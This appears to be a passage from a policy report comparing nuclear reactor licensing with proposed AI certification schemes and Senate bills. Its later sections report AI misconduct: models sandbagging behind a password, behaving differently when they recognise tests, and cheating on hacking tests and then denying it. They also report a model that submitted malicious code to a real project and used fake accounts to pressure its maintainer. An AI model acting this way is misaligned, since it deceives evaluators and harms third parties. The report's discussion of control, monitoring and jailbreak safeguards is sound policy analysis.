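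Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that 72% of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. New safety rules caused some of this increase by requiring engineers to redo designs and document more of their work. For the containment building around the reactor, the researchers estimated that direct interference by safety personnel caused about 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017. The estimate leaves out safety improvements designers made beforehand, so the full effect of safety rules on the building's cost could be larger. Direct construction of the building accounted for only 3 to 4% of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987.

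Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide the blame for a whole plant's extra cost and delay. They compared a model of a well-run American project of the 1980s, which took 72 months, with a model of a typical one, which took 98. In their comparison, regulators accounted for 22% of the additional cost and 13% of the additional time, or about three and a half of the 26 months. But they calculated these shares by assuming that regulators were to blame for all the rework caused by starting construction with an unfinished design. They also attributed over a third of the delay to late deliveries, whereas Stewart (2022), in an MIT doctoral thesis, found that late deliveries had only a small effect and that human error and orders to change the design caused most of the modeled delay.

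These estimates measure different things, so they can't be added up. Regulation plausibly accounts for about a fifth to a third of the cost overruns, and more if one counts the requirements already built into the designs. Interest and rising prices account for about a quarter of the increase up to the mid-1970s, and poor management for a share at least comparable to regulation's. Nobody has put a convincing percentage on weak demand, but it was probably the main reason utilities stopped ordering reactors.

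Experience abroad also suggests that the American cost increase was not inevitable. The 2016 paper covered 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere. Costs fell in South Korea, where a single utility owns all the reactors. Koomey and colleagues caution that the Korean figures came from that utility and were unaudited.

### Attempts to speed up the NRC

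The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make efficiency part of its mission, cut the hourly rate for applicants with advanced designs by about half, and set a 25-month limit for reviewing some familiar designs at existing nuclear sites. In May 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. The order enforces the limit by capping the fees the agency can collect for a review, so a late decision costs the NRC money, but the applicant still can't build without a license.

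By late 2026 the NRC was rewriting most of its rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a single proposal of 553 pages. Some smaller changes are already final:

- Hearings used to take years, and often began only after the staff had finished their review. Under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), hearings will run alongside the review, and most should finish in about a year.
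- Applicants can reuse test data from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the military authorized outside NRC licensing. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that they must still show that their own plant meets the NRC's requirements.

In November the agency also narrowed the work of its independent advisory committee to new designs and major safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) links the change to the order's deadlines.

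Reviews have become faster, though not only because of the order. The NRC approved NuScale's larger design six days after the president signed the order, and the reviewers already knew the earlier version. In December 2025 the staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. But it was for a construction permit under the old two-step route, and TerraPower still needs an operating license.

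The NRC is attempting all this while losing staff. In May 2026, FedScoop reported high attrition and growing workloads at the agency, and senators at a budget hearing asked about the risks of faster licensing. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it had received a year earlier. One of the auditors' concerns was whether the agency had enough knowledgeable people to review licenses.

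The NRC has also become less independent of the White House. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and another executive order requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. Acharya (2026), in *Independence does not mean isolation*, reports that the chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy while calling for faster licensing. In a September letter to Nieh, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings under the order and asked whether the NRC had examined their combined effect on safety. The committee singled out a proposal to drop the requirement that operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. This change would lower the safety standard as well as shorten the review, and an AI regulator under pressure to meet a deadline could do the same.

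### Changing rules and fixed waits

Reactor builders seem to have lost more from rules that changed during construction than from waiting for permission. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* calls new requirements for unfinished plants the best-documented cause of rising American costs. The finding that most of the increase came from labor and materials also supports this, but less than it appears to, because the study could not separate the effects of new rules from those of bad management. Waiting was also unusually cheap in the 1970s, because inflation exceeded the interest rate on construction loans in five of the years between 1971 and 1981.

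Retraining a finished model because the regulator had added a test would be the AI equivalent of rebuilding part of a reactor. Congress could prevent this by requiring the regulator to judge each model under the standards in force when the developer applied. The NRC's backfit rule gives existing plants partial protection of this kind. The NRC normally has to show that a new requirement would substantially improve safety and justify its cost, unless the change is needed for adequate protection of the public. An AI regulator would need a similar exception and would probably use it more often, since researchers are still discovering what dangerous models can do.

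A fixed wait would burden AI developers more than it burdened power companies. A reactor may run for 60 to 80 years, so an 18-month review equals only about 2% of its working life. Most frontier models would be obsolete before a review that long ended.

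## A certification scheme for AI modeled on aircraft, and who must prove what

Reactor builders lost a lot when rules changed during construction. Aircraft makers have some protection against this because they agree with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the requirements for a new design before testing it. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador adapts this process, called type certification, to frontier AI. He proposes a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy, whose approval each model would need at several points between the first plans and release.

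Salvador chose aviation partly for its safety record. As of 2024, two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve some of the credit. The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX after Boeing covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of the planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Following one model through certification

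Suppose a company plans to train a model, Heron, using 3 × 10^26 operations. The steps Heron would go through come from *Certified Safe*.

The company first reports how much computation it plans to use. Heron is over the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it needs certification. (The regulator may also call in a model slightly under the threshold, or one with an unusual design.) For a project this large, the regulator appoints a board of its own senior officials and independent machine learning experts, which can refuse approval at any later stage. Heron's developer then applies for authorization to train. The application has five parts:

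- the model's design, training data and intended users
- a timetable, with the amount of computation for each stage of training
- predictions of how capable the model will be at several points during training, each with a margin of error
- safety measures that would be adequate even for a model somewhat more capable than predicted
- the security of every data center that will train or store the model

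The board examines the capability predictions most closely, and is unlikely to authorize training if it can't verify the reasoning behind them. The developer has some reason to predict accurately, because overestimating the model's capabilities means paying for security it doesn't need, while underestimating them may lead the board to halt the training run.

Suppose the board authorizes a four-month run. The developer periodically saves and tests a copy of the unfinished model, known as a checkpoint. After six weeks, Heron is much better at hacking than the developer predicted. The developer has to revise its later predictions, and the board can require tighter security. The board could stop the run in an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly. Heron is less alarming than that, so training continues.

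Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer write two documents. The certification basis lists the requirements for release, and the certification plan describes the experiments that will show whether Heron meets them. Aviation requirements can be as specific as having an airliner's emergency lights work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. Similarly, the regulator adds a special condition on hacking for Heron because of what the checkpoints showed.

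Writing the requirements during training saves time, but Heron's developer will have paid for much of the training before it learns what release requires. The owners of the Shoreham nuclear plant were in a similar position when the evacuation rules changed.

After training, the developer runs the planned experiments, trying to bring out Heron's worst behavior, and submits the results as they come in. The regulator gets full access to the model, repeats some of the experiments, ideally without telling the developer which ones, and may add its own. Heron fails the hacking requirement. The developer could train it further, but would then have to repeat a large sample of the tests. Instead, the developer asks to release Heron only to vetted security companies.

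The board reviews all the evidence together and issues a deployment card that lists the permitted uses. Any other use is illegal, so Heron can't be deployed until the board issues the card, even if the board is late. The certificate doesn't need regular renewal, but the developer has to retest Heron as people find new ways to make it more powerful, report incidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. The developer can correct a newly discovered fault without taking the model offline, as long as it tells the regulator. If the developer breaks the rules, the regulator can fine it or withdraw the certificate.

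### The five hardest problems

Salvador grades a dozen obstacles to this scheme and rates five "deep", meaning the scheme can't succeed without significant further work on them.

One is illegal use. A company might get one model certified and then sell another, or quietly use a model internally before certification. It might also make a model seem weaker during tests. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until the user enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar, fitting 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. An employee eventually told regulators, and Salvador recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers at AI companies.

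The regulator also needs a list of requirements that covers every serious danger, and nobody yet knows how to write one. Small failures may combine into a large one that no single requirement covers. Even with a good list, developers would need experiments that reliably show whether a model meets each requirement.

The fourth problem is the compute threshold. Salvador cites a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as those at the threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would have to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but lower it to keep covering dangerous models.

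Finally, Salvador worries that the United States could lose its lead in AI if certification takes too long, and doubts that the regulator could speed up enough without making its decisions less reliable.

### A simpler scheme with two licenses

Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a simpler scheme a year earlier, with one license for developing frontier models and another for releasing them widely. To get a development license, a company would have to show that its security and risk management were adequate. To get and keep a release license, it would have to show that the model meets a set of safety standards. American law already has controls similar to the development license on early-stage work in other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can fly them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins have to register with the government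 and submit to inspections.

If the development license covered the whole company, this scheme would probably slow development less than *Certified Safe* would, because the company wouldn't have to defend new capability predictions before every run. Anderljung and colleagues also thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

The two proposals also treat doubt differently. Anderljung and colleagues would allow a restricted release if assessors found no severe risk in Heron but were still unsure. In Certified Safe, the developer must satisfy the board that every requirement is met, so the same doubt could keep Heron off the market.

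### Who has to prove what

Any licensing law, including the bills now before Congress, has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It can assign the burden of proof in at least three ways, and each makes a different mistake more likely.

| What the law requires | If the evidence is inconclusive | Mistake it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shows that the model is safe | The model waits | Blocking a safe model |
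| The developer shows that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities | The model waits, but only if the doubt concerns those abilities | Releasing a model with a danger that nobody listed |
| The government shows that the model is dangerous | The model goes ahead | Releasing a dangerous model |

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is easier than showing that it is safe in general. A developer might ask experts to try everything they can to get the model to help a beginner build a biological weapon, and report that they failed. Anderljung and colleagues would count an ability as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model, so repeating information found in any library would not count. But the experts may not try hard enough, or may test the wrong abilities.

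This kind of proof also stops working as models improve. Once a model can help build a weapon, its developer has to rely on safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests and checking who the customers are. A rule based only on the model's abilities would block the model no matter how good the safeguards were.

If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, it needs access to the model, and if it can't require that access, it may find proof only after the model has caused harm. The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute.

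### What a safety case can establish

*Certified Safe* suggests that safety cases about the more abstract requirements use Goal Structuring Notation, a method engineers already use for submarines and railways. The developer starts with a general claim, such as "Heron is safe enough for vetted security companies to use". It divides this into narrower claims about particular dangers, and keeps dividing them until test results or other evidence can support each one directly.

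*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which Salvador draws on, proposes giving each claim a probability and combining the probabilities. This could be demanding for a case with many claims. Suppose each claim is 99.7% likely to be true, the claims are independent, and the case fails if any claim is false. A case with 10 claims is then about 97% likely to hold, and a case with 100 claims about 74%. The developer could raise the figure by leaving some dangers out of the case, which would not make the model safer.

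*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator set a maximum level of risk and that the developer show its risk is below that level. The evidence could cover the model's behavior, internal workings and training, and the company's security and emergency planning. The FAA has a similar rule for commercial space launches, which limits the expected number of casualties to 0.0001. Engineers can estimate that number because they understand falling debris and explosions. As Salvador acknowledges, nobody has a reliable way to calculate a comparable figure for most AI risks. The regulator could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided that it is already below a clearly unacceptable level.

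A safety case can also rest on safeguards. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that it won't leak sensitive data. Testers build models that try to steal the data, and the company measures how well its controls stop them. The argument depends on the testers having brought out the model's full abilities, and on the controls working at least as well in real use. If the argument succeeds, it shows that these controls would probably prevent this particular harm, but not that the model itself is trustworthy.

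Such arguments have since become harder to make. They usually rely on monitoring, which often includes reading the text in which a model plans its actions, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Would a strict standard amount to a ban?

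A law that requires developers to prove their models are safe would in effect ban frontier AI if no existing method can provide that proof. There is good evidence that none can. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 30,000 clean trials would support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 tasks, and a company can run that many automatically. The main difficulty is that the calculation assumes the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both, and a model that recognizes tests may behave differently during them.

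AI models now commonly recognize tests. When the AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 would behave as intended, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test, though it didn't necessarily behave differently in all of them. A figure from Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect on behavior. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

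A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could mislead a regulator much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, even if nobody at the AI company intended it. Cheating can also make test scores misleading. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in one set of hacking tests cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

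An incident in July 2026 shows how hard test behavior can be to interpret. During a hacking test at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, though it caused no real-world harm.

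Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people, so it might not have spared people it believed to be real. Newer models behaved better, though Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were in a test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

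Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. If they are right, a regulator would have good reason to refuse a license to a model that behaves badly in tests, but only weak reason to license one that behaves well and recognizes tests. Current tests would then help a government that has to show danger more than a developer that has to show safety.

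### Standards that rise with capability

Supporters of licensing can reply that regulators rarely demand certainty. The NRC, for example, requires "adequate protection". An AI regulator could start with a modest standard and make it stricter as models became more capable. *Certified Safe* allows for this. Early requirements could be broad principles, followed by precise rules as the regulator gained experience. Approval before training could wait until models were more attractive to thieves.

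The regulator could also require the best safeguards currently available, which improve over time. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the institute's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. A law requiring safeguards to last for several hours would have blocked only the older generation, while one requiring unbreakable safeguards would have blocked both.

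So licensing doesn't have to be a ban, at least for models whose worst plausible failures are limited. The reply is weaker for a model that could do irreversible damage, since a determined attacker can spend several hours on an attack. The evidence would also have to improve as fast as the models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by early September 2026 and published its safety report on Mythos 5.2 by mid-November, while monitoring was getting harder. If this continues, the regulator will have to choose between accepting weaker evidence and holding back the most capable models until safety research catches up. Some supporters of slowing AI would welcome holding models back, because the pace of safety research would then limit the pace of development.

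### Models that never leave the company

Suppose the board had refused to let anyone outside the company use Heron. If the law required approval only for release, the company could still use Heron to write code and help design its successor. The company would lose revenue, but its research could continue at nearly the same pace.

AI companies already face this choice. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also discussing whether to keep future frontier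 models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A strict release gate might even encourage companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, where outside researchers can't study them.

*Certified Safe* closes this gap in principle by treating internal use as a form of deployment that needs its own approval, though with fewer requirements on matters such as bias. This would be hard to enforce. A finished model is essentially a file that employees can copy, and there are no customers to notice that it is in use. Inspectors would also struggle to tell illegal use from permitted testing, because the developer has to run the model to produce the evidence for certification. The law could require a company to keep records and limit how many employees or how much computing power it may assign to a model before approval, but regulators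 would probably still depend on whistleblowers. A training gate would help more, because the regulator would know about the model before it existed and could make limits on internal use a condition of training it.

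## Senate licensing frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Between September 2023 and September 2025, American senators published four plans for federal control of advanced AI, each with bipartisan support. The first two were outlines that called for a license, but the two bills that followed do not include one. Congress has passed none of them. All four are much shorter than *Certified Safe*, but the bills are precise enough to show what a developer could do while awaiting the government's decision.

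### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing four months earlier.

A framework from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office first proposes a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register with this body. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit any company that applied for a license.

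These conditions mostly concern the company rather than its models. A developer would have to test its models, but the framework sets no standard for a model to meet and no point at which the licensing body would review the results. On that reading, the license resembles a bank license, and a developer would wait for approval only at the start. But the senators also wanted licensing to include "the registration of information about AI models". The framework does not distinguish registration from licensing, and a strict regulator could have turned registration into a review of each model.

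The framework has no compute threshold, so it would have covered far more companies than the later plans, which start at 10^26 operations and would have left out even GPT-4. It also covers more kinds of harm, including breaches of privacy and civil rights, over which people could sue AI companies. State attorneys general might share enforcement. The oversight body's staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, to prevent regulatory capture and discourage moves between the regulator and the industry. None of the later plans includes such rules.

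Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). CSET, a Georgetown University research center, pointed out that some terms would have to be defined before AI developers could be licensed. The two senators did not introduce a licensing bill in 2023. In 2025 they introduced a bill on testing advanced models that would have the government study licensing rather than require it.

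### The April 2024 letter

The second plan came from Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. In April 2024 they wrote to the four senators who ran the Senate's AI working group. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), published by King's office, called the plan the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI.

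The senators were concerned about biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), they conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried about what would happen when a single tool gathered it for people with no expertise. They cited a researcher who had obtained instructions for a dirty bomb from a language model. The model's first answers contained widely available information, but further questions produced more precise estimates and recommendations.

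The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, provided they were general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It has rules for three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report big purchases.
- **Training.** A developer would notify the regulator before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. It would not need approval.
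- **Release.** A developer would have to pass an evaluation and obtain a license. The evaluation could consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient.

This is the only one of the four plans that clearly requires approval before a model is released. It also has tiers, so the regulator could license a low-risk model for anyone to download and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. A developer with a risky model could then sell restricted access while it worked on better safeguards, which would make a cautious decision easier for both the developer and the regulator.

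The senators did not settle on a regulator. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for threats to national security. The choice would probably have affected the speed of licensing, because a new agency would take longest to set up and a committee has to get its members to agree. The Energy Department already had supercomputers, national laboratories and staff used to handling secrets.

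The framework sets no deadline for the evaluation, so a developer would have had to wait however long the regulator took. The senators may have meant to add a deadline later, since they described the letter as an attempt to start a dialogue.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, praised the effort in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but objected that the four risks all involve people misusing a model. It wanted the framework to cover models that their own developers can't control, which could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them. That objection looks stronger since Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026.

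The working group did not take up the idea. Its report largely sidestepped the threat to human survival, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), and Romney complained that the United States had still taken no regulatory action against uses of AI that could pose such a threat.

### S. 5616: an office that may review models

In December 2024 the same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned their framework into a bill. S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by an under secretary with national security experience.

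The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds radiological threats to the list of risks. The office could require developers to test only for the listed risks. The Commerce Secretary would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years. Only Congress could make those changes, so the office could not raise the threshold to reduce its workload.

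The office would have a year to design an evaluation, which developers would then carry out themselves. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan) calls it a "take-home test". To design it, the office would first estimate how easily a person could create one of the listed threats without a covered model. The test would measure how much the model increased that baseline risk, and the office would judge whether the developer had added sufficient safeguards. A model containing a great deal of knowledge about viruses could therefore still go on sale if its developer had made that knowledge hard enough to extract.

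Letting the developer run the test saves the office time but makes the results easier to manipulate. Under S. 5616, the office could demand any additional materials it needed for a review, which might include access to the model. But the bill doesn't require the office to check the developer's results with its own tests, whereas the regulator in *Certified Safe* would do so.

#### How long a review could take

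A developer that wants to release a covered model must run the evaluation, notify the office in writing and send it the findings. The under secretary may then open a review, which the office must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. The office then has 5 more days to tell the developer the result. If the under secretary decides the developer hasn't done enough to reduce the listed risks, she can prohibit the model's deployment but must explain why.

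The developer can request a second review, which the office must grant and prioritize, and can also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who may confirm or change the decision. Each step has its own 90-day limit.

| Step | Longest time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 90 days | 90 days |
| Office reports the result | 5 days | 95 days |
| Second review | 90 days | 185 days |
| Office reports the result | 5 days | 190 days |
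| Appeal to the Commerce Secretary | 90 days | 280 days |

The longest path is therefore 280 days, or a little over nine months. A developer that skipped the second review and appealed immediately would have an answer within 185 days. A developer that finishes a new model every 6 months would have its next model ready before a 280-day dispute over the previous one ended.

The total leaves out the time a developer would spend improving its model between reviews and any delay between the notice's arrival and its acceptance by the office. The bill doesn't define acceptance, so the office could presumably return a notice it found incomplete and delay the start of the review period, much as Frances Kelsey did with the thalidomide application. The bill also doesn't limit the number of reviews, so a developer whose model failed twice could repair it and ask for a third.

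#### Releasing a model without waiting

S. 5616 does not require a developer to wait for the under secretary's decision before releasing a model. Section 8(d) requires the developer to run the evaluation, notify the office and submit the findings before release, but sets no waiting period after the notice. Section 9(a) forbids deploying a model only if the under secretary has already prohibited it. A developer could therefore file its notice and release the model on the same day.

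If the office then opened no review, the developer would need no further permission. If it opened one, the developer could keep selling the model until the office finished the review and prohibited the model, perhaps three months later. By then, a prohibition would do little if the developer had already published the model's weights.

The sponsors seem to have expected developers to wait. Hassan's office describes pre-deployment reviews similar to those of CFIUS, with a "presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks". The bill doesn't contain that phrase, but it creates the presumption by letting a model go ahead unless the reviewing office acts against it.

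Section 8(e) offers a way to close the gap by letting the Commerce Secretary set timelines for a developer's duties. A Secretary could probably use it to require notice 95 days before release, long enough for the first review, but a different Secretary could require a week's notice or none. The bill's effect on release timing would then depend mainly on a regulation that each administration could rewrite.

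S. 5616 is closer to a notice requirement with a veto than to a license. The office must find that a model's risks are insufficiently mitigated before it can block the model, and if it can't decide, the model stays on the market. The bill attaches no consequence to the office missing its 90-day deadline. American courts generally don't take a power away from an agency merely because it acted late, so a developer couldn't be certain that it was safe from a prohibition once the deadline had passed.

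Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and the office could fine companies up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules.

#### Staff and money

The under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointment and pay, which would help the office compete with AI companies for researchers. The office could also hire ordinary civil servants, and eight other agencies would each have to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorizes $50 million, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

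Fifty specialists might be enough at first. If five companies each submitted two models a year, roughly as Belfield expected, and every review took the full 90 days, the office would have two or three reviews open at any time, with about 20 specialists for each. With 100 models a year, it would have about 25 reviews open, with two specialists for each. That could happen if many more companies crossed the threshold, or if the office treated every substantial update as a new model. The bill does not specify whether it should.

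An overworked drug regulator keeps applicants waiting. The review office could instead reduce its workload, because it may decline to open a first review. A staff shortage would therefore lead to fewer reviews rather than a longer queue, and cutting the office's budget would speed up releases.

#### Training and internal use

The 2024 framework would have required developers to notify the regulator before a training run. S. 5616 drops this requirement. It would make owners of very large data centers, those capable of 10^20 operations a second, report where the centers are, but not what anyone trains in them. At full speed, such a center would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days, so the office would at least know which sites could produce a covered model.

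Developers would also have to follow standards for protecting model weights and for reducing the listed risks during training, including in their choice of data. These standards might add some work to a training run, but the run would not need anyone's approval. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could still use a model it was barred from deploying for its own research. It is unclear whether the bill covers a model used only inside the company, because a covered model must be accessible to users in the United States, and the company's own employees might not count as users.

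None of these duties would have started quickly. The office would have had a year to write its regulations, and developers could have kept releasing models in the meantime because the duty to evaluate a model depended on those regulations. Romney called the bill a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. He retired two weeks later, when that Congress ended and the bill lapsed.

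### S. 2938: compulsory testing

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was then warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China.

The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, including the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model without meeting these requirements. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, the maximum under S. 5616, with no upper limit.

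The list of dangers is much longer than in the 2024 plans. It includes loss of control, such as a model pursuing goals its designers did not intend or resisting being shut down, and "scheming behavior", such as a model hiding its true capabilities from its operators. It also includes threats to infrastructure, civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market. Testers would have to match the methods of sophisticated attackers. The department would also advise Congress on whether AI might reach superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape human control by modifying itself. It would develop options for preventing or managing this, including nationalization.

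#### Does a model have to pass?

S. 2938 would ban deployment by a developer that refuses to participate or to hand over information, but it contains no safety criteria for models. The department would send each developer a formal report on the risks it had found, but it could not refuse a model, so the developer could still release one found to be dangerous. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) incorrectly described a ban on deploying a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) more accurately describes a duty to submit product information before deployment.

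S. 2938 could still cause a long delay because it doesn't define "participate." If participating means giving the department the model and answering questions, a developer can then release the model immediately. If it means staying until the tests are finished, the developer has to wait for the department, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. The department could also keep asking for more information, since a developer that fails to provide it may not deploy. The department could therefore keep a model off the market for longer than the 280 days in S. 5616, even though S. 2938 gives it no power to block one. The first reading fits the wording better, because the bill requires the program to "offer" testing and never mentions completing it.

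This ambiguity matters more because the bill provides no new money, a gap Coyle (2025) points out in *Review*, a commentary on a chemical security blog. The department would have to find expert testers for every frontier model within its existing budget, so developers could face a long queue if they had to wait for the results.

Coyle also argues that the bill creates a regulatory scheme in practice, because developers face penalties for withholding information, and that it would certainly grow into active regulation. He is right that the duties are real, but active regulation is less certain, because the department would need another law before it could refuse a model. He adds that nothing stops the department from releasing the information under the Freedom of Information Act. That danger is probably smaller than it sounds, because the act already exempts trade secrets and classified material.

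The bill goes further than S. 5616 in one respect. It defines a developer to include anyone taking steps to start a covered training run, and developers must participate whether or not they plan to release the model. The Energy Department could therefore probably ask for the weights of a model that a company had finished but kept for itself. The company might reply that a purely internal model isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the definition also requires. If the department won that argument, it would learn about dangerous models earlier than the Commerce office would have, but it couldn't stop anyone from using them.

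#### A plan for licensing

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", suggest ways to monitor AI hardware, and consider whether a new agency was necessary. The department would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

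Collecting evidence first is reasonable because nobody knows what an AI license should require. It resembles the gradual approach that Carpenter and Ezell suggest, but it would be slow. The first plan would arrive about a year after the bill passed, with no more than nine months of testing behind it, and Congress would then have to write, pass and fund a licensing law. Several generations of models could come out before anyone needed a license.

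#### What happened to the bill

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it. By June 2026, the committee had not acted on the bill, which had two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*.

Interest revived in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about their companies' products. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reported the letter in the Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* and noted that most Senate legislation needs 60 votes. Hawley said the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted more process around it to make sure it continued.

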